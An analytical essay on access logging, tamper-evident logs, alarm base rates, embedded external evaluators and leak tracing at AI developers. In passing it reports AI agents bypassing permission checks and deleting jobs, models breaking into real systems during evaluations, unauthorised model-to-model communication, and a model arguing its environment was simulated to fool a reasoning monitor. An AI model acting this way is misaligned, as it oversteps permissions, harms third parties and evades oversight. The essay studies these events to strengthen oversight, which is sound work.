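British and American government testers have gained access mainly through agreements with developers, so a company can influence what they see and for how long. That may explain why the UK institute had so little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

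When a government runs classified tests, the developer itself may not see the full results. Anthropic disclosed in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates its models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results. Little else about classified tests is public, but the detailed findings presumably stay on government systems, where a developer's access logs could not record who reads them.

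### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the company, because tests of a finished model miss harm that the model may do there before release and reveal little about how well the company monitors it. The paper cites the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good example, though Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator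 when it published the paper.

Anthropic moved first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for the METR team. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for METR at Anthropic, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports them, differ from Apollo's at OpenAI:

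| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Information from staff | Staff may share it as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
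| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say whether they were justified | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has also given up its veto over what this METR team publishes. METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish, Infobae reports.

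Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Judging by the terms OpenAI and Apollo have announced, he is right, because OpenAI selects the material according to what each assessment needs. The rule on conversations restricts Apollo further. If an employee tells Apollo about a failed test that left no accessible record, OpenAI can refuse to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it may not repeat what the employee said.

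Employees may still hesitate to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Staff need written rules about what they may tell an evaluator, because an honest employee could otherwise lose their job over a conversation the company had publicly encouraged.

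Financial ties also complicate independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

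By late November, both companies had begun to carry out their pledges, and Anthropic had gone further. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't affect development decisions. It will be hard to judge whether they do until evaluators publish a finding that a company would rather not act on.

### Where the developer's log ends

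An access log covers only systems that the developer controls. If the company in the invented example emails its report to an outside evaluator, the log gains one entry. Five of the evaluator's staff may then read the file, and one of them may describe it to a biologist for advice. The developer can't find out that these six people know the result unless the evaluator tells it.

A developer can log what outsiders read in a clean room or on a company laptop because the reading happens on its own systems, but the log ends once a file is downloaded from them. Neither method records what reviewers already know. When METR assessed the section on automated research, it drew on non-public information from an earlier review, which a list of the files Anthropic sent for the later review would not have included.

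A recipient has to keep its own record from the point where the developer's log stops. The record should identify the exact version received, who sent it, when, and on what terms. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets both sides confirm that they hold the same version. The recipient should also list everyone who reads the result or hears about it, with the date and the reason, and track copies, notes and drafts until they are returned or destroyed. Gomez and colleagues recommend following recognised chain-of-custody standards, which are rules for documenting everyone who has handled a piece of evidence.

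Evaluators have their own reasons to keep a record of what they saw, even when they work on a developer's laptops. If the company under review has the only record, they can't easily prove later that it withheld a file.

Records of who has read restricted results matter most for evaluators who work for several developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that these evaluators could inadvertently carry knowledge from one company to another. METR now has a team inside Anthropic and is preparing assessments at OpenAI. Neither company can tell from its own log whether the same person has read restricted results from both, but METR could if it kept a list.

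## Recording who opened a result

The company in the invented example knows that 120 people opened its report because its file server automatically logged each time someone opened it. Such a record is usually more complete than one that people fill in from memory, but only if the software covers every route to the file and nobody changes the entries afterwards.

### What one entry contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. FedRAMP, the government programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, republishes it. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* gives the logging rules from the edition that NIST last modified in May 2026. Each record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and which people, programs or objects it involved. This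 list is a sensible minimum for AI companies' evaluation files, though nothing in it is specific to those companies.

NIST's accompanying guidance, which Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces, suggests details that can supply this information, including time stamps, network addresses, filenames and identifiers for users or running programs. An entry for the report on the failed test might look like this, with invented details:

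| Field | Example | NIST item |
|---|---|---|
| Person or software account | Employee 218, using her own account | Identity |
| File and version | Result R-0417, version 3 | Identity (of the object) |
| Action and outcome | Download, allowed | Type of event, outcome |
| Time | November 3, 2026, 14:05:22 UTC | When |
| Device and system | Laptop L-2291, evaluation file server | Source, where |
| Authority for access | On the owner's list until November 30 | None |

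NIST does not explicitly ask for the version or the authority for access, but it lets organisations add their own information, and both are worth adding. Suppose version 2 of a report contained a working exploit, which the owner moved to a separate appendix in version 3. If the log recorded only the report's title, investigators could not tell which readers had received the exploit.

The authority field shows which permission the server relied on. Employee 218 may have opened the report because its owner had put her on the list, or because she still had access from a job she left last year. In the second case, the company needs to remove an outdated permission that the other fields would not reveal.

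The server should also record refused attempts to open a result. Many are innocent, since people click on links without knowing that a file is restricted, but a refusal can be the only evidence that someone was looking for a result they weren't supposed to see.

An access log can record a file as opened when nobody has read it. Search software, virus scanners and backup programs open files, and some systems load a preview when a user selects a file. Each entry should therefore show whether the account belongs to a person or a program, and whether the file was previewed or downloaded.

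The log is itself sensitive. A filename such as "cyber test failed, final" reveals the conclusion to anyone who can read the entry, and an outsider could use the list of readers to decide whom to approach. Logging a neutral reference number instead of the filename keeps the conclusion out of the log. To protect the list of readers, the developer has to restrict the log much as it restricts the results.

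### Moving the entry to a separate store

If the access log stays on the file server, the server's administrator can probably edit it. The administrator can often open every file as well, so the log is least reliable for the person with the widest access. The usual fix is to send each entry to another machine with different administrators.

When employee 218 asks for the file, the file server checks her permission and writes an entry, ideally before it releases the file, so that a crash can't leave a download without a record. A forwarding program then sends the entry to the log store, which accepts new entries but prevents the file server from changing old ones. The forwarding program keeps its own copy until the store confirms receipt, in case the connection fails.

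Until a log entry reaches separate storage, the file server's administrator can still delete it. Under NIST's controls on separate storage, the organisation chooses how often to transfer entries. An administrator who downloads a file in the morning has all day to delete the entry if transfers happen nightly, but very little time if they happen every few seconds.

The clocks on the two machines also need to match. NIST requires time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a known offset from it. If the file server's clock runs ten minutes fast, the log can make it look as if an employee downloaded a report after a journalist described it.

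FedRAMP requires cloud services in all three classes it lists to protect their logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Only the most demanding, Class D, must also keep the logs on a physically different system or component and protect their integrity cryptographically. None of the three has to use write-once storage, which physically prevents changes, or get a second person's approval before deleting records. A developer that follows only the requirements for the lower classes could therefore meet the standard while storing the log on the same system as the files it covers.

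Developers also have to decide what happens when logging fails. NIST requires an alert to designated staff, and an optional control shuts down or limits the system unless another way of logging is available. A shutdown prevents people from reading results unrecorded, but it could lock out staff who need an old test result during an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to block access to working exploits and pathogen details and let people open everything else while a backup system records who opened what.

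### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Keeping the log in a separate store protects it from the file server's administrator, but the store's own administrator could still change an entry. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it.

The method relies on a hash function, which calculates the short codes that also identify a file's version. The same data always give the same code, or fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

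h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint after entry i. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

A toy version can be worked out on a pocket calculator. Each entry is just an employee's number. To calculate an entry's fingerprint, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the employee's number, square the result and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

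Employee 412 opens the report first. The square of 412 is 169,744, so the first fingerprint is 744. Employee 218 opens it next. The sum 7 × 744 + 218 is 5,426, whose square is 29,441,476, so the second fingerprint is 476. Employee 652 opens it third. The sum 7 × 476 + 652 is 3,984, whose square is 15,872,256, so the third fingerprint is 256.

Now suppose that the log's administrator wants to protect employee 218 and replaces her number with 304.

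| Entry | Original employee | Original fingerprint | Employee after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 744 | 412 | 744 |
| 2 | 218 | 476 | 304 | 144 |
| 3 | 652 | 256 | 652 | 600 |

If the administrator changes only the employee's number, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 144 for the second entry but finds 476 in the log, and knows that something is wrong. But the administrator can recalculate the chain too, and replace 476 with 144 and 256 with 600. The log is then consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone.

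The only remaining evidence of the change is the original fingerprint, 256, if somebody else wrote it down. The latest fingerprint must therefore go to a person who cannot write to the log, such as an internal auditor or an outside evaluator. When that person compares their 256 with the log's 600, they know that somebody changed an entry, but not which one. To find it, they need an earlier fingerprint or an older copy of the log.

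The holder regularly needs a new fingerprint and the number of entries it covers. If one arrives every hour, the administrator can rewrite only the entries added since the last delivery without contradicting the holder's latest fingerprint. The count makes it easy to check whether anyone has cut entries off the end, since a shortened chain is still internally consistent.

A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries behind it, so an outsider can hold it without learning who read what. But it's useful only if somebody recalculates the chain and checks it against the fingerprint. An auditor who stores the fingerprints for three years before checking them won't discover a change until then, if at all.

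The toy function is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so entries with the same fingerprint are easy to find. For example, changing employee 218 to employee 366 would also give 476, so the administrator could blame employee 366 without changing any fingerprints. SHA-256, a widely used function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry with the same fingerprint as a given entry.

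### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the latest fingerprint of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later fingerprint. In a log of a million entries, that could mean nearly a million steps. A computer does this quickly, but the auditor also needs the later entries, which show who opened other results.

A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four entries, A, B, C and D, the software first calculates a fingerprint for each. It combines those of A and B into one and those of C and D into another, and then combines these two into a single fingerprint called the root.

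To check entry C without reading A, B or D, the auditor needs C itself and two fingerprints from the company, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. She calculates the fingerprint of C, combines it with D's, combines the result with that of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root she already holds. If they match, C was in the log when she received the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds one fingerprint to the check. Twenty doublings turn one entry into about a million, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Checking one among a billion would take about 30.

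The software should add a random number to each entry before it calculates the fingerprint. Otherwise an auditor who received the fingerprint of D could work out its contents by trying each of the company's 3,000 employees, with likely times and files, until one matched.

Suppose the company accuses employee 218 of downloading the report and she denies it. Without revealing the other readers, the company can show an investigator that her entry was already in the log on the evening of November 3, when an outside evaluator received the root. A manager therefore couldn't have invented the entry weeks later. As with a chain, the check is worthless if the administrator can also replace the root.

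The tree is less helpful if she wants to prove that she never opened the report. A short check can show that an entry is in an ordinary log, but somebody has to search the whole log to show that no such entry exists.

A chain or a tree cannot show that an entry is true. If a colleague used employee 218's unlocked laptop to download the report, the entry would name the wrong person but still have a valid fingerprint. NIST has a separate control for "irrefutable evidence" that a person performed an action, and FedRAMP requires that control only in Class D. A digital signature made with a hardware key comes closer to such evidence than a password, but it still can't establish who was using the laptop.

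A fingerprint also cannot show that the log is complete. If the server never recorded an event, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the last one the server wrote. Numbering the entries helps to detect deletions, but not events that the server never logged.

### What never reaches the log

People learn much about a result in ways that an access log doesn't record. For example, an analyst might open the report once and show it on a screen to 30 colleagues. The log would list one reader, although 31 people would know the result. Software also doesn't record when one of them mentions the result in conversation.

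Summaries cause a similar problem inside the computer system. When a manager writes "the model failed the cyber test" in a chat message, the message is a new document with its own permissions. The original report's log doesn't show who reads the message or who receives it when someone forwards it. The developer can log the chat system too, but would still struggle to recognise which messages contain the conclusion.

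A log entry from a shared account doesn't identify the person who opened the result. If six engineers use one account to maintain the evaluation software, "evaluation-admin opened R-0417" could refer to any of them. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* sets out the current logging rule in NIST's guidance for contractors that hold sensitive government information. It requires the identity of the "individuals, subjects, objects, or entities" involved, and an account name might satisfy that wording. The earlier edition of the guidance required organisations to be able to trace actions uniquely to individual users, so a developer should meet that older requirement too.

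An access log may also not record every time someone reads a copy of a report. A person who downloads the report can read it on a laptop for months, but the log will contain only the download. Someone with access to the backups can restore the report elsewhere and read it there, and the developer will have no record of this if it logs only the file server.

AI agents can make the log overstate or understate what a person has seen. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as file search. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a model failed, and it opens 400 documents before replying with two paragraphs. If it uses her account, the log will record her as opening all 400, though she saw only the reply. If it uses its own account, her name may not appear, although she has learned the conclusion of a restricted result.

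A log entry for an agent should name both the agent's account and the person who gave it the task, and link to the instruction and the reply. Even a short task could produce a large log. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed its section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, with access to much of the company's internal material. Anthropic could use a log of every file the model opened to see what it could have drawn on, but would need the text of the review to see what the review's readers learned.

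Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent starts other agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, recounts a case from the Risk Report itself. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and also ran without monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

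Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had only read restricted files, nothing would have been missing, and probably nobody would have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

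### The setting that switched off a log

Logging can also fail across a whole system. An internal setting left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, for about 133 million exchanges. The same setting also turned off logging. The August 2026 Risk Report covers the failure in section 4.5.8.2.2, according to Zvi.

The missing entries concerned use of the models, not access to evaluation results. Normally, when a filter flags an exchange as possibly dangerous, the system records the flag so that someone can review it. During these eleven months, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report, as quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic still had the conversation transcripts, as rud.is points out.

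Anthropic used those transcripts to reconstruct much of what it had missed. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers.

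Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since staff could have read only a tiny share of the rest.

A developer that failed to log who opened its evaluation results would find the gap harder to fill than one that failed to log flags on model conversations, because it could still search the transcripts of those conversations. Opening a report leaves the report unchanged. If the file server recorded no openings for eleven months, the company might find some of them in network records or on employees' laptops, but those records would be less complete than the transcripts.

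Anthropic's failure was also hard to notice because one setting controlled both the filters and the log. If the filters had stopped while the log continued, the unblocked exchanges would have appeared in it, and somebody might have asked why. The software that logs who opens evaluation results should likewise be separate from the software that grants access, so that an exemption from one doesn't exempt anyone from the other. The system should also log any change to its logging settings, and a second person should have to approve the change.

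The kind of alert NIST requires for broken logging might not have helped, because such alerts typically detect a crash or a full disk, and here the software was running as configured. The absence of flags could have been a better warning. Sonnet 5's 1,197 transcripts average about 109 a month. The original filters might have flagged more or fewer, but a platform with this much traffic and regular attempts to provoke dangerous answers should have produced some flags.

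A developer can test for this kind of logging failure by opening a dummy restricted file every hour and raising an alarm if no entry reaches the log. The test has to cover every route people and programs can use to reach the files. At Anthropic, a test from an ordinary employee's account would have found nothing wrong if the log was off only on the contractors' platforms. The developer therefore needs a complete list of routes, because it won't test any that it leaves off.

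Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and reported "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report describes at least one similar issue. According to Zvi, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the company's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. Both failures left the models working normally, so employees had no practical reason to look for them.

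### What developers have disclosed about their logs

Anthropic has published a goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", that could cover access to evaluation results. By the time its models cross its threshold for automating research, it plans to collect and centralise logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Zvi judged that the August report showed marginal progress on this and related goals. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether opening an evaluation report counts as a critical development activity.

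Anthropic made a firmer promise about customer data when it announced that it would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. It said it would log all human access to that data. Restricted evaluation results need the same kind of log, so Anthropic presumably has the technology to keep one for them.

Anthropic's other disclosures mostly concern model weights. rud.is counts ten controls in the August report, including central monitoring for unusual activity and a requirement that privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats, and outsiders can't tell which six. Anthropic has also named the groups of employees who may read the passages it cuts from its public reports, but that doesn't show who opened them.

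OpenAI has dismissed three people over how sensitive information was accessed and handled, which suggests that the company can trace at least some access. It might have used file logs, messages or a colleague's report, but it isn't clear from the public accounts which.

No large developer appears to have published which fields its access logs for evaluation results contain, what share of its systems the logs cover, how many people opened a particular restricted result, or whether anyone outside the company holds fingerprints of the log. Some may have these practices without publicizing them, since security teams rarely describe their tools in detail.

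*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to report on a related matter, who can use a company's unreleased models. It asks developers to tell regulators how many people have each level of access and to describe their monitoring and logging. The guide is meant to fit the laws in California and New York and the European Union's Code of Practice, but its authors acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice.

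Delaney and colleagues want this information to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description of the safeguards could help a malicious insider avoid them. This is reasonable, and Anthropic had a similar concern when it omitted specific weaknesses of its monitoring from its public report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. But secrecy is easier to justify for a list of systems without logging than for simple facts about the log. For example, a developer could reveal that 120 people opened a restricted report, and that an outside evaluator receives the log's latest fingerprint every hour, without showing anyone how to read the report undetected.

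## Reviewing the logs and tracing leaks

A developer learns nothing from an access log, even a complete and unaltered one, unless somebody reads it. One of several purposes for reading it is routine review, in which the owner of a result checks on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, whether each person who opened the result had a reason to. Most findings are ordinary, such as a permission left over from an old job.

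Alerts are faster than log reviews because software checks each access as it happens and notifies someone if it looks unusual, for example if an employee downloads 40 reports at two in the morning. An investigation starts later, often because a journalist has published something confidential, and investigators work backwards from the leak to the people who could have caused it. Unlike investigators, people who review logs or answer alerts don't know whether anything went wrong, and in most cases nothing has.

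### Why most alarms are false

Suppose staff at the example company open restricted results 50,000 times a month. Five of these openings are improper, meaning the reader had permission but no work-related reason. The company buys software that flags 80% of improper openings and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The software will flag 4 of the 5 improper openings and about 500 (1%) of the other 49,995. The security team will therefore get about 504 alarms a month, and only one in 126 will be true. The vendor could still honestly describe the software as 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of all openings correctly.

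This is the base-rate problem. When the event to be detected is very rare, even a small error rate on all other events produces far more false alarms than true ones. Checking 504 alarms at 15 minutes each would take 126 hours, or most of one person's working month, and the team would still miss one improper opening.

Catching more of the improper openings barely helps, as these variations on the same invented figures show:

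| Change to the alarm system | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| It catches every improper opening | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of proper openings instead of 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| It checks only 2,000 openings by people outside the project, which include 4 of the 5 improper ones | 3.2 | 20 | 14% |

The last change requires only a reliable record of who works on what, not better software. But with this change, nobody checks the fifth improper opening, which was by someone on the project. People on a project are the most likely to know what a result is worth to a competitor or a journalist.

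False alarms also wear reviewers down. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. During an overhaul in spring 2026, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. If reviewers dismiss correct warnings about faults that common, they will probably do worse with improper openings that occur once in 10,000.

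### An email on the same night

Hospitals have more experience with this problem than AI developers, because medical staff can often open the records of patients they aren't treating. The most useful evidence on how to respond is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), a controlled trial at one large academic medical centre.

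Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 members of its medical staff who had opened a patient's record without permission and without being on the team that treated the patient. The centre emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, on the night of the access, and did not email the other 225. The email said that the recipient had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violated the patient's privacy.

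Of the 219 staff who got the email, 4 (2%) improperly opened a record again before the end of July. In the other group, 90 of 225 (40%) did, a total of 326 more times. The centre disciplined everyone in both groups, but only after the trial was over, so actual punishment can't explain the difference.

The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, although the centre chose the recipients at random, and its paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must be left over from another study. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells hospitals software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this could easily produce a gap between 2% and 40%, but the paper's 95% effectiveness figure comes from a single hospital and may not hold elsewhere.

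An AI developer may not see the same effect. The trial measured repeat offences, and 313 of the 326 repeats in the control group involved the same patient as the first offence. These offenders seem to have been checking repeatedly on someone they knew. An employee who wants to leak a safety test result needs to open it only once, and she already knows the result by the time the warning email arrives. A determined person could also respond to a warning by asking a colleague for the results, and the log would then show fewer improper accesses even though she was still seeking the information.

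The hospital could also tell fairly clearly which accesses were improper, because it knew who was treating each patient. Few AI developers can have as good a record of which results an engineer needs for their work. The hospital later verified that every access in the trial was a real breach, so no one was warned by mistake. At the company in the invented example, 125 out of 126 warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and the trial doesn't show how staff react to mistaken warnings.

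A developer could offend employees less by asking why they opened a file instead of accusing them. An automatic message might read, "You opened R-0417 last night. Please tell its owner what you needed it for." The 504 alarms would then produce about two messages per employee per year, each taking perhaps a minute to answer, and the security team would look into only missing or strange replies. This would take little of an honest reader's time. It would also show people who opened a file out of curiosity that someone had noticed, which I expect was the source of most of the benefit in the hospital.

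More monitoring does not necessarily make the threat of punishment more effective. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the more staff thought their computer use was monitored, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the rules. Perhaps people who already feel watched don't need the threat, or perhaps they resent it. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and its sample may not have been representative even of that hospital. The paper recommends telling staff that they are monitored and making the monitoring as unintrusive as possible, which seems sensible whichever explanation is right.

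### Three months of unread transcripts

Alarms and emails are useless for records that nobody examines. AI developers have had a serious failure of this kind, though it involved safety test transcripts rather than access logs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into simulated computer systems. A misconfiguration let the models reach the real internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations while the software recorded all of it.

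The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the company began its review on July 23. The review started two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by July 24.

Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, did not know that the environment was connected to the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached had not detected the break-ins either. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In its August post, Anthropic added that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

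Random sampling often misses rare events. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were part of the three incidents. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and in August it came across a set the agent had missed while it was preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Casar's office had asked the company whether it could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

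Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Two stages are a reasonable answer to the base-rate problem, since a quick scan discards 98% of the transcripts and Claude reads only the rest. But Claude doesn't read any transcripts that the scan wrongly discards.

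In a letter to Anthropic on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not told him whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A developer should be able to say who is responsible for reviewing each log it keeps. If it can name only a team, such as the security team, probably no particular person thinks the review is their job.

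The person named to read the logs must also be able to get others to act. Casar's letter also cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its internal teams had observed unauthorised communication between models in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated it as significant.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in its analysis of the Anthropic incidents that "logs no one queries are archaeology." It also noted that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence, and looked at it only because of another company's disclosure. An access log would pose the same problem if a developer's own managers had misused a restricted result, because the developer would hold the log.

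Access logs are easier for software to search than transcripts because each entry has the same few fields, but they are harder to interpret. A transcript contains the model's commands and often its written reasoning, whereas an access log shows that employee 218 opened a file but not why.

### Having AI read everything

Anthropic plans to have AI read records that would otherwise go unread. Its "eyes on everything" plan for central logs has a target date of January 1, 2027. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour, and training that departs from the published constitution meant to shape Claude's character.

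Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap on October 19, 2026, but left this goal open. The goal's wording and date had not changed since May, and none of the twelve updates on the page mentions progress towards it. Anthropic did complete another goal, on testing its safeguards, almost three months early. The company describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade itself on them openly. It also thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so a long delay would leave the records incomplete when it expects to need them most.

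Parts of the system already exist. Anthropic's February Risk Report lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as well as monitoring of proposed code changes and security. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models. These measures mainly cover what AI agents do. The company has disclosed much less about how it would look for worrying behaviour by employees, including what would count as worrying and who would review the alerts.

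The base-rate problem gets worse as the records grow. If a central store receives 10 million entries a day and the AI wrongly flags only one in 100,000, somebody still has to deal with 100 false alarms every day, some of which will implicate innocent colleagues.

An AI that reviews logs can also be misled by them. After the incidents, Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the transcripts. One new kind looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because it accepted the model's long argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

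The same weakness could affect an AI searching an access log. If employees must give a reason when they open a restricted file in an emergency, a dishonest employee will write a plausible one. The AI should therefore check the reason against records the employee doesn't control, such as the list of current incidents or the assignments in the personnel system.

Anthropic says in its policy that once models can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so it wants very high standards of proof by then. A developer that uses one Claude model to search for misconduct by another should at least have people check a random sample of the log entries the first model judged harmless.

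### From a news article to a list of names

A company can use an AI that has access to its internal documents and messages to look for the source of a leak, as OpenAI reportedly does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays an article in The Information based on one person familiar with the matter, the security team gives the text of a news story to a custom version of ChatGPT. This version can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists the people who had access to them.

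It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or what makes the version special. The Decoder points to an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented, which lets staff analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary language and could be used for the same purpose. This is a guess, but it is plausible because such a system can easily match a paragraph to similar ones.

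The tool as described lists everyone who could have opened a document, 200 people in the invented example. Adding the access log would reduce the list to the 120 who did open it. After a second leak, the investigator can narrow the list further by looking for people who opened both files, but it then becomes easy to accuse the wrong person.

Suppose a newspaper publishes details from the report on the failed test, which 120 of the 3,000 staff opened, and later from another report, which 150 opened. If the two groups of readers have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of people in both is

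120 × 150 / 3,000 = 6

About six people would therefore have opened both reports even if none of them had spoken to a journalist. If one more employee opened both and leaked them, the list of people who opened both would have about seven names. Without other evidence, each person on it would have about a one in seven chance of being the source.

An employee who opened both reports has about an 86% chance of being innocent, even though only 0.2% of innocent employees would have opened both by chance. An investigator who mistakes the 0.2% for the chance that such an employee is innocent would conclude that the employee is almost certainly guilty. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

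Real readers are not a random selection of the staff, and this makes matters worse. If both reports circulated only among the 600 people who work on or near evaluations, the expected overlap is 120 × 150 / 600, or 30 people. A third leak makes the difference larger still:

| Reports leaked, with their number of readers | Expected overlap if readers come from all 3,000 staff | Expected overlap if they come from the same 600 |
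|---|---|---|
| Two (120 and 150) | 6 | 30 |
| Three (120, 150 and 100) | 0.2 | 5 |

Among 600 people with related jobs, about five should have opened all three reports even if none of them leaked anything. An investigator who assumes that readers come from the whole staff will wrongly think that finding one such person is unlikely to be a coincidence. The heaviest readers of safety results will appear in almost every overlap, and they are likely to be the people whose job is to review those results.

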